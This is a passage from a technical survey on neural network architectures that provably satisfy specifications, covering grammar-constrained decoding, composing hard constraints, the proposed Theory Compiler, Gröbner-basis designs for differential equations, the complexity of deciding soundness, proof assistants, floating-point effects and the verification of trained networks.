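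Another option is to draw several strings with the mask and reweight each by the product of the probabilities that the mask left in place at each step. The weight is 0.01 for 00 and 0.9 for 11. This also gives the correct ratio on average, but it can only choose among the strings it has drawn. With ten draws, there is a 35% chance that all of them are 00.

Two methods from 2026 do the work before generation. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) trains a small corrector for each grammar on 1,000 unmasked outputs. The corrector estimates expected future grammaticality from a summary of the parser's state, without using the rest of the text. This would be enough in the example, because the state after a 0 differs from the state after a 1. In longer texts, two passages can leave the parser in the same state even though the model would continue them very differently, so the correction is only approximate.

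*GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask and retrains the model to work with it. A masked model could still produce exactly the correct probabilities if it began with 0 one time in eleven, but GrammarRL trains the model to give good answers rather than to match the original model's probabilities. Its training signal includes how well a reference model can reconstruct the input from the output. On the Gloss task, it scored up to 0.559 with a single pass. Without this training, always taking the most likely token scored 0.339, and a method that generated ten candidates and repeatedly reweighted them scored 0.236.

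### Strict formats and reasoning

A strict format can also limit what a model can compute. Suppose the grammar allows only "yes" or "no". The mask is sound and complete, since the model can produce both answers, but the model has to choose after a single pass through its layers. Without the mask, it could first write out intermediate steps and use them as input for later tokens. Li and Cotterell cite several proof that transformers can recognise more languages when they can write such steps. The format therefore prevents the model from computing some functions from questions to answers.

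*CRANE* (2025) explains this loss theoretically for very restrictive grammars that permit only the final answer. It also proves that adding suitable rules to the grammar can always preserve the model's reasoning ability. For example, the new grammar could allow any text, then a marker, then "yes" or "no". On two sets of hard reasoning problems, one in mathematics and one in logic, the resulting method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than both ordinary constrained decoding and unconstrained decoding. The full output no longer fits the original grammar, so a program that expects only "yes" or "no" must first remove the marker and everything before it.

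## Combining constraints and automating the design

Most specifications contain several requirements, and a designer may already know a sound architecture for each one. Stacking these architectures can still produce an unsound network, because a later one may break a requirement that an earlier one guaranteed. Any program that derives architectures from specifications has to account for this interaction.

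### Two sound designs that fail together

Suppose that, for x between 0 and 1, f(x) must never fall as x rises and must never exceed 1 − x. Non-negative weights guarantee the first requirement, and a correction layer that replaces the output z with min(z, 1 − x) guarantees the second. If the monotone network computes x, the corrected output is min(x, 1 − x), which satisfies the second requirement but violates the first because it rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls to 0.

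Reversing the order doesn't help. A layer that outputs the highest value reached so far makes any function monotone. When it is applied to min(x, 1 − x), the output stays at 0.5 from x = 0.5 onwards and exceeds the cap, which falls to 0 by x = 1.

The first step in finding a design that works is to determine which functions meet both requirements. The cap 1 − x is 0 at x = 1, so any such function has f(1) ≤ 0. Conversely, a monotone function with f(1) ≤ 0 is at most 0 everywhere, because it never decreases, and so it respects the cap, which is never negative. The joint permitted set is therefore the set of monotone functions with f(1) ≤ 0, which does not depend on the slope of the cap.

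An architecture for this set is min(0, N(x)), where N is a monotone network. It is sound because min(0, z) never decreases and never exceeds 0. It leaves every permitted function unchanged, so it is complete if the family of monotone networks is. For one input and continuous piecewise linear functions, that family is exactly complete if it uses both ReLU and its mirror image. A rising function is a constant plus one ramp for each piece, and a piece from a to b with slope m contributes

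m · min(b − a, max(0, x − a))

which needs no negative weights. So A = H within this background class.

Another matching design is N(x) − max(0, N(1)), which shifts the whole function down if N(1) is above 0. When N(x) = x, the first design outputs 0 everywhere, and small changes to the weights don't change its output for any x above 0. The second design outputs x − 1, which keeps the shape the network has learned, so it should be easier to train.

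The designer wants the intersection of two permitted sets, which stacking doesn't generally compute. Stacking does work when the second step preserves the first property and doesn't change functions that both constraints permit. For example, capping a monotone network would keep it monotone if the cap rose with x, and averaging a monotone network over a swap of its inputs also keeps it monotone. A reviewer of a stacked design should look for a proof that each added step meets these conditions.

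### The Theory Compiler

Hevapathige and Seneviratne propose a program, the Theory Compiler, that would do such derivations. Their paper is a research agenda without experiments, and nobody has built the program.

The compiler's input is a *domain theory* with three parts: the quantities involved and their types, a set of *primitives*, and the relations that govern how the primitives combine. Each primitive has a type, and a map called κ assigns a standard module to each type:

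| Type | Primitive | Module |
|---|---|---|
| Sym | a group of symmetries | a layer that is equivariant under the group |
| Cons | a quantity that must be conserved | a module that enforces this as a hard constraint |
| Diff | an operator from a differential equation | a restricted class of functions |
| Caus | a graph of causes and effects | a generative model with the structure of the graph |

A parser would extract the primitives and check that the relations fit their types. A synthesiser would then apply κ and join the modules. The output would be an architecture, a training loss, an evaluation procedure and a certificate of soundness. Hevapathige and Seneviratne expect language models to help translate scientific prose into the formal language, but not to parse arbitrary text unaided.

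They name three open problems. The first is the specification language. A richer language can express more theories, but a program may no longer be able to decide whether a theory is well formed. They suggest a decidable core with a more expressive layer on top. Even if type checking is decidable, a well-typed theory can contradict itself. For example, adding f(0) ≥ 0.1 to the example above produces a theory that is still well typed but permits no function.

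The second problem is composition. For two theories T₁ and T₂, they want an operation ⊗ on architectures such that

κ(T₁ and T₂) = κ(T₁) ⊗ κ(T₂)

and they don't know whether one exists. Stacking fails this test in the example above. The design that works relies on f being at most 0 everywhere, which follows from the two requirements together but from neither alone. A program that computes ⊗ would have to derive such consequences as well as connect modules.

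The third problem is to produce machine-checkable proofs of both inclusions for any compiled architecture. Nobody knows how hard this is in general.

Hevapathige and Seneviratne illustrate the idea with a task from medicine: ranking genes by how likely they are to cause developmental and epileptic encephalopathy, a group of severe epilepsies. Few confirmed causal genes are available as training data, but biologists know a lot about how the genes interact. The theory has three primitives:

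- A causal graph records which genes regulate which. It becomes a graph network that passes messages only in the direction of regulation.
- A conservation law for the flux through each pathway becomes a hard constraint layer.
- A symmetry between genes in a shared pathway becomes an equivariant aggregation step.

They write that the resulting architecture provably cannot violate the direction of regulation or the symmetry, but they list as unsolved whether these modules can be compiled separately and whether anyone can certify the result. The concern is justified. Suppose gene A regulates gene B in the same pathway. An aggregation step that pools the pathway's genes and feeds the result back to each gene would send information from B to A, against the direction of regulation. Swapping the two genes would also reverse the arrow between them, so they are not interchangeable. The joint theory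 can therefore require symmetry only under swaps that leave the causal graph unchanged.

The example also departs from the table by turning a causal graph into a graph network instead of a generative model, so κ is not yet a fixed rule. The first milestone, planned for one to two years, is to automatically derive a known architecture for classical mechanics or molecular symmetries, with a machine-checked proof of soundness. Hevapathige and Seneviratne expect the full pipeline to take more than five years.

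### Do compiled designs need less data?

Hevapathige and Seneviratne conjecture that, if the data are consistent with the theory, a compiled architecture will generalise at least as well as any hand-made one that encodes the theory approximately, and will need asymptotically fewer training examples. They argue that a soft constraint leaves forbidden functions in the set a network can realise, so the compiled architecture's set is strictly smaller, and learning theory gives better bounds for smaller sets.

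For a finite set A and m random training examples, a standard bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every function in A at once:

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln |A| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

There are 2³² yes/no functions of five binary inputs, of which 7,581 are monotone. With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root in the bound is 0.35 for the full set and 0.24 for the monotone functions. Requiring monotonicity therefore roughly halves the number of examples needed for the same bound.

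The conjecture does not follow from this, because the formula gives an upper limit on error, and reducing that limit does not necessarily reduce the error. The larger set also contains the target, and training may find the target there just as quickly. In the HardNet experiment with training data from the whole range, the plain network and the network trained with a soft penalty had slightly lower errors than the network with the hard constraint.

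A strictly smaller set also does not always have a better bound. For infinite sets, the usual measure of complexity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the functions can label in every possible way. For example, the functions on [0, 1] that output 1 when x ≥ t and 0 otherwise have VC dimension 1 whether t ranges over [0, 1] or only [0, ½].

The hand-made set may also be the smaller one. Non-negative weights with ReLU give only convex functions, so this design is sound but incomplete for monotonicity. If the target is convex, the same bounds favour this design over a complete one. Keeping every permitted function available can increase the amount of data needed.

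Finally, a wrong specification excludes the true function, as in the drug-dose example, and more data cannot remove the resulting error. The conjecture assumes that the specification is correct, which a designer cannot take for granted.

The most favourable evidence comes from Hendriks, Jidling and colleagues (2020), in *Linearly Constrained Neural Networks*. They modelled a two-dimensional flow (f₁, f₂) that neither gains nor loses fluid anywhere, which means that

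∂f₁/∂x + ∂f₂/∂y = 0

One way to enforce the equation ∂f₁/∂x + ∂f₂/∂y = 0 is to train a network g with a single output and set f₁ = ∂g/∂y and f₂ = −∂g/∂x. The equation then holds for every setting of the weights, because the two second derivatives cancel. In simulations with noisy measurements, this design was as accurate with 500 measurements as a standard network was with 4,000.

Studies of symmetry have more mixed results. They often compare equivariant networks with ordinary networks trained using *data augmentation*, which adds transformed copies of the examples to the training data.

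- Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, simulated the interactions of rigid bodies. Equivariance reduced the amount of data needed, but augmentation closed the gap after enough passes through the data. For a given amount of computation, the equivariant networks were always better.
- *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) reports that, on a molecular benchmark, equivariant networks improved faster as data increased. With little data, however, the augmented network was sometimes more accurate.
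- *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) finds that the advantage of equivariant networks grows with scale.

Hevapathige and Seneviratne also predict that hard constraints will strictly beat soft penalties when data are scarce. Augmentation, like a penalty, encourages a property without guaranteeing it, so the second result counts against this prediction. They add that the whole conjecture fails if soft constraints match hard ones given enough data. That is likely on inputs like the training data, because a flexible network can usually learn the target from enough examples. No compiled architecture exists, so none of these experiments tests one, but they do suggest that a correct hard constraint often saves data, by an amount that depends on the task and on the alternative.

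### Nye's construction from logical axioms

*Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (Nye, 2025) claims to provide such a compiler for logic. It claims a one-to-one correspondence between logical theories and architectures, and says that logical violations are "mathematically impossible" in the resulting networks. The paper covers theories with finitely many axioms and finitely many connectives, such as "and", "or" and "not", and reports no experiments.

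The construction has three steps:

1. Write the theory as a *Lawvere theory*, a mathematical structure that contains every expression the connectives can form and treats two expressions as equal if the axioms make them equal.
2. Give each connective a differentiable function with trainable weights. Each axiom then becomes an equation that the weights W must satisfy. Nye writes these equations together as G(W) = 0.
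3. Connect the functions in the shape of the formula, and train the weights subject to the equations.

For ordinary true/false logic, Nye gives these functions, where σ is the sigmoid and β sets its steepness:

- x and y: σ(β(x + y − 1.5))
- x or y: σ(β(x + y − 0.5))
- not x: σ(β(1 − 2x))

At β = 10, "and" gives σ(5) ≈ 0.9933 for two true inputs and σ(−5) ≈ 0.0067 if only one is true. The outputs reach 1 and 0 only in the limit as β goes to infinity, so at any finite β some axioms hold only approximately. One of De Morgan's laws is that "not (x and y)" equals "(not x) or (not y)". For two true inputs both sides should be 0, but at β = 10 the left side is about 0.00005 and the right side is about 0.0067.

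Nye proves that the error of a single gate on exact 0/1 inputs is at most 1/(1 + e^(β/2)). For axioms whose expressions have depth d, the error bound is a constant times (β√2/4)^d · e^(−β/2). If the constant is 1, this bound exceeds 1 at β = 10 and d = 4, so it is vacuous there, because outputs between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

A better guarantee is easy to prove for β = 10. If every input to a gate is within 0.008 of the correct 0 or 1, the number inside σ is at least 10 × (0.5 − 0.016) = 4.84 away from zero, on the correct side. Since σ(−4.84) is less than 0.008, the gate's output is also within 0.008 of the correct value, so formulas of any size give the right answer after rounding. The guarantee fails for small β. At β = 2, "and" gives 0.731 for two true inputs. Joining two such results with "and" gives 0.481, so four true statements combined this way round to false. Nye suggests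 raising β gradually during training, so the early stages have no such guarantee.

The gates above have fixed weights, so they have nothing to learn. A trainable gate computes σ(w₁x + w₂y + b). With w₁ = w₂ = 10, it is "and" for b = −15 but "or" for b = −5. Using the same weight for both inputs guarantees that "x and y" equals "y and x", which makes this axiom a hard constraint. The other axioms depend on the weights satisfying G(W) = 0, and Nye writes that training "must enforce" these equations. The proposed method takes each step along the surface of weights that satisfy the equations, then moves the weights back onto the surface. The algorithm checks the equations only to within a tolerance.

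For standard true/false logic, this surface is empty. One law requires "x and x" to equal x, so for x = 1 the gate would have to output exactly 1, which a sigmoid with finite weights never does. A is therefore empty, and the architecture is only trivially sound.

The correspondence theorem is also weaker than the announcement. Nye calls a network "structurally logical" if its layers implement the connectives and its weights satisfy the axioms' equations. The theorem matches each such network with a model of the theory, which is an assignment of functions to the connectives that obeys the axioms. This match follows largely from the definition, and it is between networks and models of one theory, not between theories and architectures.

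The axioms also constrain only the connectives, not the function the whole network computes. A network built from "and", "or" and "not" can compute any Boolean function, including ones that break monotonicity or symmetry, such as "x and not y". A designer who needs either property has to guarantee it another way.

Sargsyan (2026), in *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, built and tested a narrower construction. The specification lists basic loops on a surface and the relations between them, and the task is to draw the path for a word such as "abba". Each basic loop has its own network, and the architecture joins the networks' outputs end to end. The path for two concatenated words is therefore the path for the first joined to the path for the second, whatever the weights.

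Sargsyan trained the networks on words of one or two letters and tested them on words of up to ten. On two circles that touch at a point, the error at ten letters was 0.054, against 0.537 for a transformer. On the Klein bottle, where the loops obey a relation, adding a network that learns the relation cut the error on words that use it from 1.52 to 0.82. A computer checked the proof for joining paths, but not the part about the Klein bottle. Sargsyan translated the specifications by hand and describes an automatic compiler as a long-term goal.

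### Gröbner bases for linear differential equations

For linear differential equations, a program can derive the design and test whether it is complete. Lange-Hegermann (2018) developed the method in *Algorithmic Linearly Constrained Gaussian Processes* for *Gaussian processes*, probability distributions over functions that statisticians use to fit curves to small data sets. The derivation doesn't involve the data, and the resulting formula also works with a neural network, as in the flow example of Hendriks and colleagues.

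The method writes the equations as Af = 0, where A is a matrix of differential operators. For the flow, A is the row [∂x, ∂y]. The program then takes three steps:

1. Find a matrix B whose columns generate all the operator vectors that A sends to zero. For the flow, B is the column (∂y, −∂x). Every function of the form f = Bg solves the equations, because ABg = 0. This proves soundness.
2. Find A′, a matrix that generates all the equations that every function Bg satisfies.
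3. Check whether the equations in A′ follow from those in A. If they do, every smooth solution has the form Bg, and the design is complete. If they don't, the solutions of the form Bg obey an extra equation that the specification doesn't require.

All three steps use *Gröbner bases*, which extend the elimination method for ordinary linear equations to polynomials, including polynomials in ∂x and ∂y. The computation can take extremely long in the worst case, but Lange-Hegermann reports that it finished instantly for every example in the paper. For one example, Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism with ten unknown functions, the program recovers the known description in terms of four potentials. After a single observation of an electric current, the model predicts a magnetic field circling the current.

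The completeness result for the flow assumes that the domain is the whole plane. On a ring around the origin, the flow (x, y)/(x² + y²) satisfies the equation, but no g produces it, because it carries fluid outward across every circle around the origin and a flow of the form Bg has no net movement across any closed curve. For neural networks, approximate completeness requires g to match the target's derivatives as well as its values. ReLU is unsuitable if B contains second derivatives, because a ReLU network's second derivatives are zero on every linear piece.

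Some equations fail the completeness test. Moser, Albert and Ranftl (2026), in *Ghost tasking for parametrized Gaussian Processes solving linear differential equations*, give the example of three pendulums of length ℓ hanging from one moving rod. For small swings, the angles θᵢ obey

ℓθᵢ″ + gθᵢ = u, for i = 1, 2, 3

where g is now the acceleration due to gravity and u is the acceleration of the rod. Subtracting two of these equations eliminates u, so the difference θ₁ − θ₂ swings freely whatever the rod does. Step 1 yields only solutions in which all three pendulums move together, and step 2 finds the extra equation θ₁ = θ₂. The design is sound but misses every solution in which the pendulums start differently.

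In general, no complete formula of this kind exists when some combination of the unknowns obeys a nontrivial equation of its own. Engineers call systems without such combinations *controllable*. The spring equation f″ = −f is an extreme case of a system that is not controllable. It constrains its only unknown, so B is zero and the design can produce only f = 0. With three different lengths, the pendulums are controllable and a complete formula exists. For partial differential equations whose coefficients vary from place to place, Moser and colleagues warn that the test may not be strict enough to capture every smooth solution, and they give a stronger condition that is.

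Later work extends the method in three directions. The first is a correct way to combine constraints. Lange-Hegermann (2020), in *Linearly Constrained Gaussian Processes with Boundary Conditions*, starts from one formula for the solutions of the equations and another for the functions that meet the boundary conditions, and computes a formula for the functions that both can produce. This is the intersection that stacking fails to compute. Suppose the flow occupies the region x ≥ 0 and must not cross the wall at x = 0, so f₁ = 0 there. Multiplying f₁ by x would satisfy the wall condition but generally break the flow equation. Setting g = x·h instead, with h unrestricted, gives

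f₁ = x · ∂h/∂y and f₂ = −h − x · ∂h/∂x

These satisfy both requirements for every smooth h, and every smooth flow that satisfies both has this form. *On boundary conditions parametrized by analytic functions* (2022) extends the algorithms to a wider range of boundaries.

The second extension, *Gaussian Process Priors for Systems of Linear Partial Differential Equations* (Härkönen, Lange-Hegermann and Raiță, 2022), removes the need for controllability when the coefficients are constant. It builds solutions from exponentials multiplied by polynomials. For f‴ − 3f′ + 2f = 0, the polynomial z³ − 3z + 2 = (z − 1)²(z + 2) gives the solutions eˣ, x·eˣ and e^(−2x), and every other solution is a weighted sum of these. For partial differential equations, an integral replaces the sum. The method covers the spring equation and the equal pendulums, and every function it produces is an exact solution.

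Moser and colleagues also handle coefficients that vary. They add at most two artificial outputs, called *ghost tasks*, which make the system controllable, and then require these outputs to be zero. For the spring, the enlarged equation is f″ + f = ξ, where ξ is the ghost task. Any smooth f solves it with a suitable ξ, and setting ξ = 0 gives the original equation. One ghost task is enough for ordinary differential equations, and an AI-assisted proof in Lean implies that one is also enough for partial differential equations with polynomial coefficients.

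In the pendulum experiment, Moser and colleagues estimated g/ℓ from a few noisy measurements. Setting the ghost task to zero at 25 points made the estimate up to five orders of magnitude more accurate than an earlier method that had to infer the rod's motion separately for each pendulum. A program can set the ghost task to zero only at finitely many points. Between them ξ may differ from zero, and f then violates the original equation, so the extension can represent all the solutions but is no longer exactly sound.

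## Checking a whole family of networks

For linear differential equations, a program can decide whether a design is complete. Whether a program could do the same for a family of neural networks depends on the logical form of the two claims. Write f_θ for the function that the architecture computes with parameters θ. Then:

- soundness: for all θ and all inputs x, f_θ meets the requirement at x
- completeness: for every function g in H, there is a θ such that f_θ(x) = g(x) for all x

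If the requirement ties two inputs together, as monotonicity does, soundness begins "for all θ, x and y" instead.

Completeness is harder to check because its definition begins with "for every function". The parameters θ and the input x are finite lists of numbers, but a function of a real input has a value at each of infinitely many points, and in general no finite list describes it. The order of the quantifiers also matters, because a single θ has to work for all x. If θ could depend on x, the constant functions would be complete for every specification, since for each x some constant equals g(x).

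### Soundness as a sentence about real numbers

In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides whether any sentence built from polynomial equations and inequalities, the words "and", "or" and "not", and the quantifiers "for all real numbers" and "there is a real number" is true. The procedure uses *quantifier elimination*, which replaces a statement with an equivalent one that has fewer quantified variables. *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition in Macaulay2* (2025) uses the quadratic equation as an example. If a is not 0, "there is a real x with ax² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4ac ≥ 0, which no longer contains x.

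ReLU can be expressed in this language, because h = max(0, z) holds exactly when h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. With one extra variable for each hidden unit, polynomial conditions can describe any ReLU network of fixed size. If the specification also consists of polynomial inequalities, soundness is a sentence that Tarski's procedure can decide.

Take a network with one input and one hidden unit, v·max(0, wx + b) + c, and require it to be monotone. Let h and k be the hidden unit's values at x and y. Soundness is then the following sentence, for all real v, w, b, c, x, y, h and k:

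- if x ≤ y,
- and h ≥ 0, h ≥ wx + b and h(h − wx − b) = 0,
- and k ≥ 0, k ≥ wy + b and k(k − wy − b) = 0,
- then vh + c ≤ vk + c.

The weights v = −1 and w = 1, with b = c = 0, are a counterexample. At x = 0 and y = 1 the hidden values are h = 0 and k = 1, so all the conditions hold, but the last line becomes 0 ≤ −1, which is false.

Elimination can also show how to repair the design. Eliminating only x, y, h and k leaves the condition vw ≥ 0, which describes exactly the parameter settings that give a monotone function. The usual rule that both weights must be non-negative is stricter, because it forbids v = w = −1 with b = c = 0, which computes the monotone function min(0, x). If x lies between 0 and 1, the function is also monotone whenever b ≤ 0 and w + b ≤ 0, because the unit never switches on and the output is constant.

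### What the decision costs

The running time of Tarski's method grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. In 1975 George Collins published the cylindrical algebraic decomposition method, whose running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. *Tarski's influence on computer science* reports a proof by Fischer and Rabin that any method for deciding sentences of length n takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0.

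Soundness sentences are among the easier ones to check because all their quantifiers are "for all". According to *Pseudo-Complex Quantifier Elimination* (2026), the amount of computation is only singly exponential when the number of switches between "for all" and "there is" is bounded. However, software usually uses a version of Collins's method, which is doubly exponential in the number of variables even without any switches.

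Matoušek's lecture notes, *Intersection graphs of segments and ∃ℝ* (2014), give an explicit bound for the best theoretical methods. For m polynomials of degree at most Δ in n variables, all with the same quantifier, the number of arithmetic operations is at most

m^(n+1) · (Δ + 1)^(C(n+1))

for some constant C. The sentence above has eight polynomials of degree at most 3 in eight variables. Even with C = 1, the bound is about 3.5 × 10¹³. With ten inputs and 100 hidden units there are 1,421 variables, and the first factor alone exceeds 10^3,900. These are upper bounds, and a particular sentence may take far less work. Still, nobody would use this method when the argument about non-negative weights proves soundness for networks of every size in a few lines.

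The problem is still hard when the weights are fixed. Deciding whether the output of a given ReLU network is ever positive is NP-hard, as *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) discusses.

### When completeness concerns only numbers

Tarski's theorem covers completeness if finitely many numbers describe each function in H. Let H be the straight lines px + q with p ≥ 0. For the one-unit network, completeness then becomes: for all p ≥ 0 and all q, there are v, w, b and c such that, for all x,

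v·max(0, wx + b) + c = px + q

This is false if x can be any real number, because the network is flat on at least one side. It is true for x between 0 and 1, since v = 1, w = p, b = 0 and c = q always work.

The sentence switches quantifiers twice, and such switches can make elimination doubly exponential. An example in Matoušek's notes starts from y = 4x(1 − x), which equals ½ at two points. Alternating quantifiers let a formula apply the previous function twice while containing its definition only once. After n rounds, the formula describes 2ⁿ applications, and the result equals ½ at 2^(2ⁿ) points. Five rounds give more than four billion points, and a formula without quantifiers has to be long enough to separate them all.

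Most specifications have no such finite description. For example, "monotone and piecewise linear" permits any number of pieces. One sentence can describe the functions with at most ten pieces, and another those with at most eleven, but no single sentence covers every number. Nor can a single sentence express a claim about networks of every width. Both kinds of claim need a general argument, like the grid construction for monotone functions.

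### Fitting a finite list of targets

A weaker check replaces H with a finite list of target functions, each given by its values at finitely many inputs. The family can compute a target on those inputs if some θ gives the right output at each. Deciding whether such a θ exists is the training problem with zero error allowed.

*Training Neural Networks is ∃R-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proves that this problem is ∃R-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class ∃R. This class ("existential theory of the reals") contains the problems that reduce efficiently to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains all of NP, and most researchers believe that it is strictly larger. The paper illustrates how hard such systems can be with the problem of packing eleven unit squares into the smallest possible square.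 A formula of modest size expresses the question, but mathematicians know only that the side of that square is between about 3.788 and 3.878.

The proof encodes equations as training examples. In a network without nonlinear activations, the weights along a path multiply, and the contributions of separate paths add. If an input of 1 travels along a path with weights y and z and the required output is 1, then yz = 1. If inputs of 1 arrive along two paths with total weights x and y and the required output is 0, then x + y = 0. Combinations of such constraints can express every problem in ∃R.

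These networks had specially chosen connections, and ordinary fully connected networks would fit the same examples trivially. In *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃R-Complete*, Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2023) extended the result to fully connected networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLU units and two outputs. They also show that some data sets of whole numbers can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights, so a search through fractions would never find an exact fit. With a single output, the problem is in NP. With sigmoid units instead of ReLUs, it isn't clear that any algorithm can decide the problem, because e^z is not a polynomial.

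Checking completeness on a finite list means solving one such problem for each target, each with its own θ. The check is therefore ∃R-hard even when the list contains a single function.

If training finds an exact fit, the family can compute the target on those inputs, but a run that ends with an error of even 10⁻⁷ doesn't show whether an exact fit exists. Both hardness results concern exact fits in the worst case, and neither paper determines whether the problem stays as hard when a small error is allowed.

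Adding hidden units avoids the difficulty for unrestricted networks. Bertschinger and colleagues note that when there are more hidden units than examples, an exact fit always exists unless two examples contradict each other. But finding the smallest adequate network is still hard. Lee (2026) proves this in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* for networks that must approximate a given target to within a set average error over all real inputs. Lee turns a logic puzzle into a target function of d inputs. The network needs at least d + 2 hidden units if the puzzle has a solution and none if it doesn't, because the constant 0 is then close enough. A program that always found the minimum could therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

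### What designers do instead

A designer can try to refute soundness by testing random weights before any training. In the one-unit family, if v and w are equally likely to be positive or negative, half of all settings violate monotonicity, so a few tries will usually find a violation. Rare violations are easy to miss. If 3,000 random settings show no violation, the designer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one setting in a thousand violates the requirement. Training doesn't choose weights at random, so it may still end at a setting that violates it. A stronger test uses the same methods as training to adjust the weights and inputs together, making the violation as large as possible.

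To refute completeness, the designer picks one permitted function and proves a lower bound on the error of every network in the family, as with √x and |x|. Computers can check these proofs too. *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure* (2026) comes with a Lean version of its main theorem, which includes such a lower bound for shallow networks.

Proving either property takes a mathematical argument, written by hand or in a *proof assistant*. A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It does not check whether the formal statement being proved matches the claim made about it, so a reviewer should read the statement itself.

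### What proof assistants have checked

Researchers have formalised neural networks, universal approximation and some results on symmetry. In *Formalizing Neural Networks*, Brucker and Stell (2026) define feed-forward networks in Isabelle both as graphs of connected units and as sequences of layers, and prove that the two definitions agree wherever both apply. Their software also imports trained networks, so a user can prove properties of one particular set of weights.

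*Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (Bryant, Woodcock and Foster, 2025) proves a universal approximation theorem in Isabelle. The theorem covers functions of one input on a closed interval, and any bounded activation that tends to 0 at −∞ and 1 at +∞. Unlike Cybenko's proof, this one gives the weights. It divides the interval into N equal parts and places a steep sigmoid at each grid point, weighted by the change in the target since the previous point. The sum is a smoothed staircase that follows the target. The proof also gives a sufficient value of N. For f(x) = x between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.1, the resulting network has 102 units, many more than necessary.

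*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) proves in Lean that ReLU networks with any number of inputs are universal approximators on every closed, bounded region. Both theorems concern unrestricted families, so they establish approximate completeness for continuous functions without any constraint. Goujon's theorem on 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks, also checked in Lean, goes further because that family is sound for a slope limit. The Lean proof that two hidden layers are enough to compute every continuous piecewise linear function establishes exact completeness.

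In *Exact Symmetry as Algebra*, Hoyos, Ubaru and colleagues (2026) use Lean to verify results about symmetry. Every layer they build from *group convolution*, which extends wrap-around convolution to other symmetry groups, is equivariant. Conversely, they prove that any multiplication rule must be group convolution if it respects the group's action and has the group's "do nothing" element as its unit. This converse resembles a completeness theorem, but it covers a single multiplication, not whole networks with activations.

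Rocq appears less often in this area. The work in Rocq and Lean that Bryant and colleagues cite is about the theory of learning, not what a family of networks can compute.

These are separate theorems about particular families, and each needed its own proof.

### Real numbers and floating-point arithmetic

Almost all these proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but computers usually run networks in *floating-point* arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation to a fixed number of bits. Rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic.

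In the common 32-bit floating-point format, the numbers just above 16,777,216 are two apart. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. A network that sums its inputs is exactly invariant under reordering in real arithmetic, but not in this format. Sorting the inputs first restores the invariance.

Some guarantees still hold after rounding. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so a network with non-negative weights and ReLU stays monotone if it performs its additions in the same order for every input and no number becomes too large to store. George and colleagues warn that graphics processors may change that order. Clipping also remains exact, because max and min only select one of two numbers. HardNet's correction multiplies matrices, so rounding can cause small violations of the bounds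 unless the designer tightens them slightly.

Small errors can also accumulate when a program applies a network repeatedly, as in a simulation. Hoyos and colleagues tested this over 400 steps. A network that had learned a symmetry from transformed examples, with an error of about 1% per step, lost the symmetry completely. When the symmetry was built into a layer, the error stayed at the level of rounding error, fourteen orders of magnitude lower. They add that even rounding errors grow exponentially in unstable systems, so more precise arithmetic only delays the loss.

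A family of networks can lose exact completeness when its weights are stored on a computer. *On the Expressiveness of Rational ReLU Neural Networks With Bounded Depth* (2025) shows that a network whose weights are decimal fractions (numbers with finitely many decimal places) needs at least ⌈log₃(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers to compute max(0, x₁, …, xₙ) exactly. For nine inputs, that is three layers. Every floating-point number is a decimal fraction, so the theorem that two hidden layers are always enough cannot hold for stored weights, even if all arithmetic is exact. With nine inputs, a network with two hidden layers and rounded weights can only approximate this maximum.

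George and colleagues split the error of a running network into three parts that add up:

- the distance from the target to the ideal network with real weights
- the change caused by rounding those weights
- the change caused by rounding during the computation

A universal approximation theorem bounds only the first. Brucker and Stell's software treats each stored 32-bit weight as an exact real number, so their proofs apply to the weights the program uses. The proofs don't account for rounding during the computation.

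To cover the third part, George and colleagues wrote a model of 32-bit arithmetic in Lean that reproduces the rounding bit by bit. Running a network in this model is slow. One step in the design of a small controller took about 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The proof also covers only the model. George and colleagues list it as an assumption, to be proved or tested for each system, that the actual hardware and its software round in the same way and add in the same order.

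## Checking one trained network

When an architecture is not sound, training may produce a network that violates the specification, so someone has to check the trained network itself. Testing a few inputs is not enough. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example with three hidden units. The network's output is close to the larger input in three tests, with 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), but it outputs 107.9 for (100, 0).

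A verifier checks every input in a stated region. This is easier than checking all possible weights at once, because the inputs are multiplied by known numbers when the weights are fixed. Wurm (2026) points out in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that linear equations and inequalities, joined by "and" and "or", then describe the whole network. The description's length is proportional to the network's size.

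### Splitting and bounding

A unit h = max(0, z) always satisfies one of two sets of linear conditions:

- on: z ≥ 0 and h = z
- off: z ≤ 0 and h = 0

Once a program has fixed every unit as on or off, the network is linear, and linear programming quickly finds an input that violates the requirement or proves that none exists for that on-off pattern. But N units have 2^N patterns, so verifiers use *branch and bound*. They first compute a bound on the output that holds for the whole region. If the bound doesn't settle the question, they split on an undecided unit and bound each branch separately.

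Take the two-unit network

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − ½), for x between −1 and 1

and the requirement f(x) ≤ 0.6.

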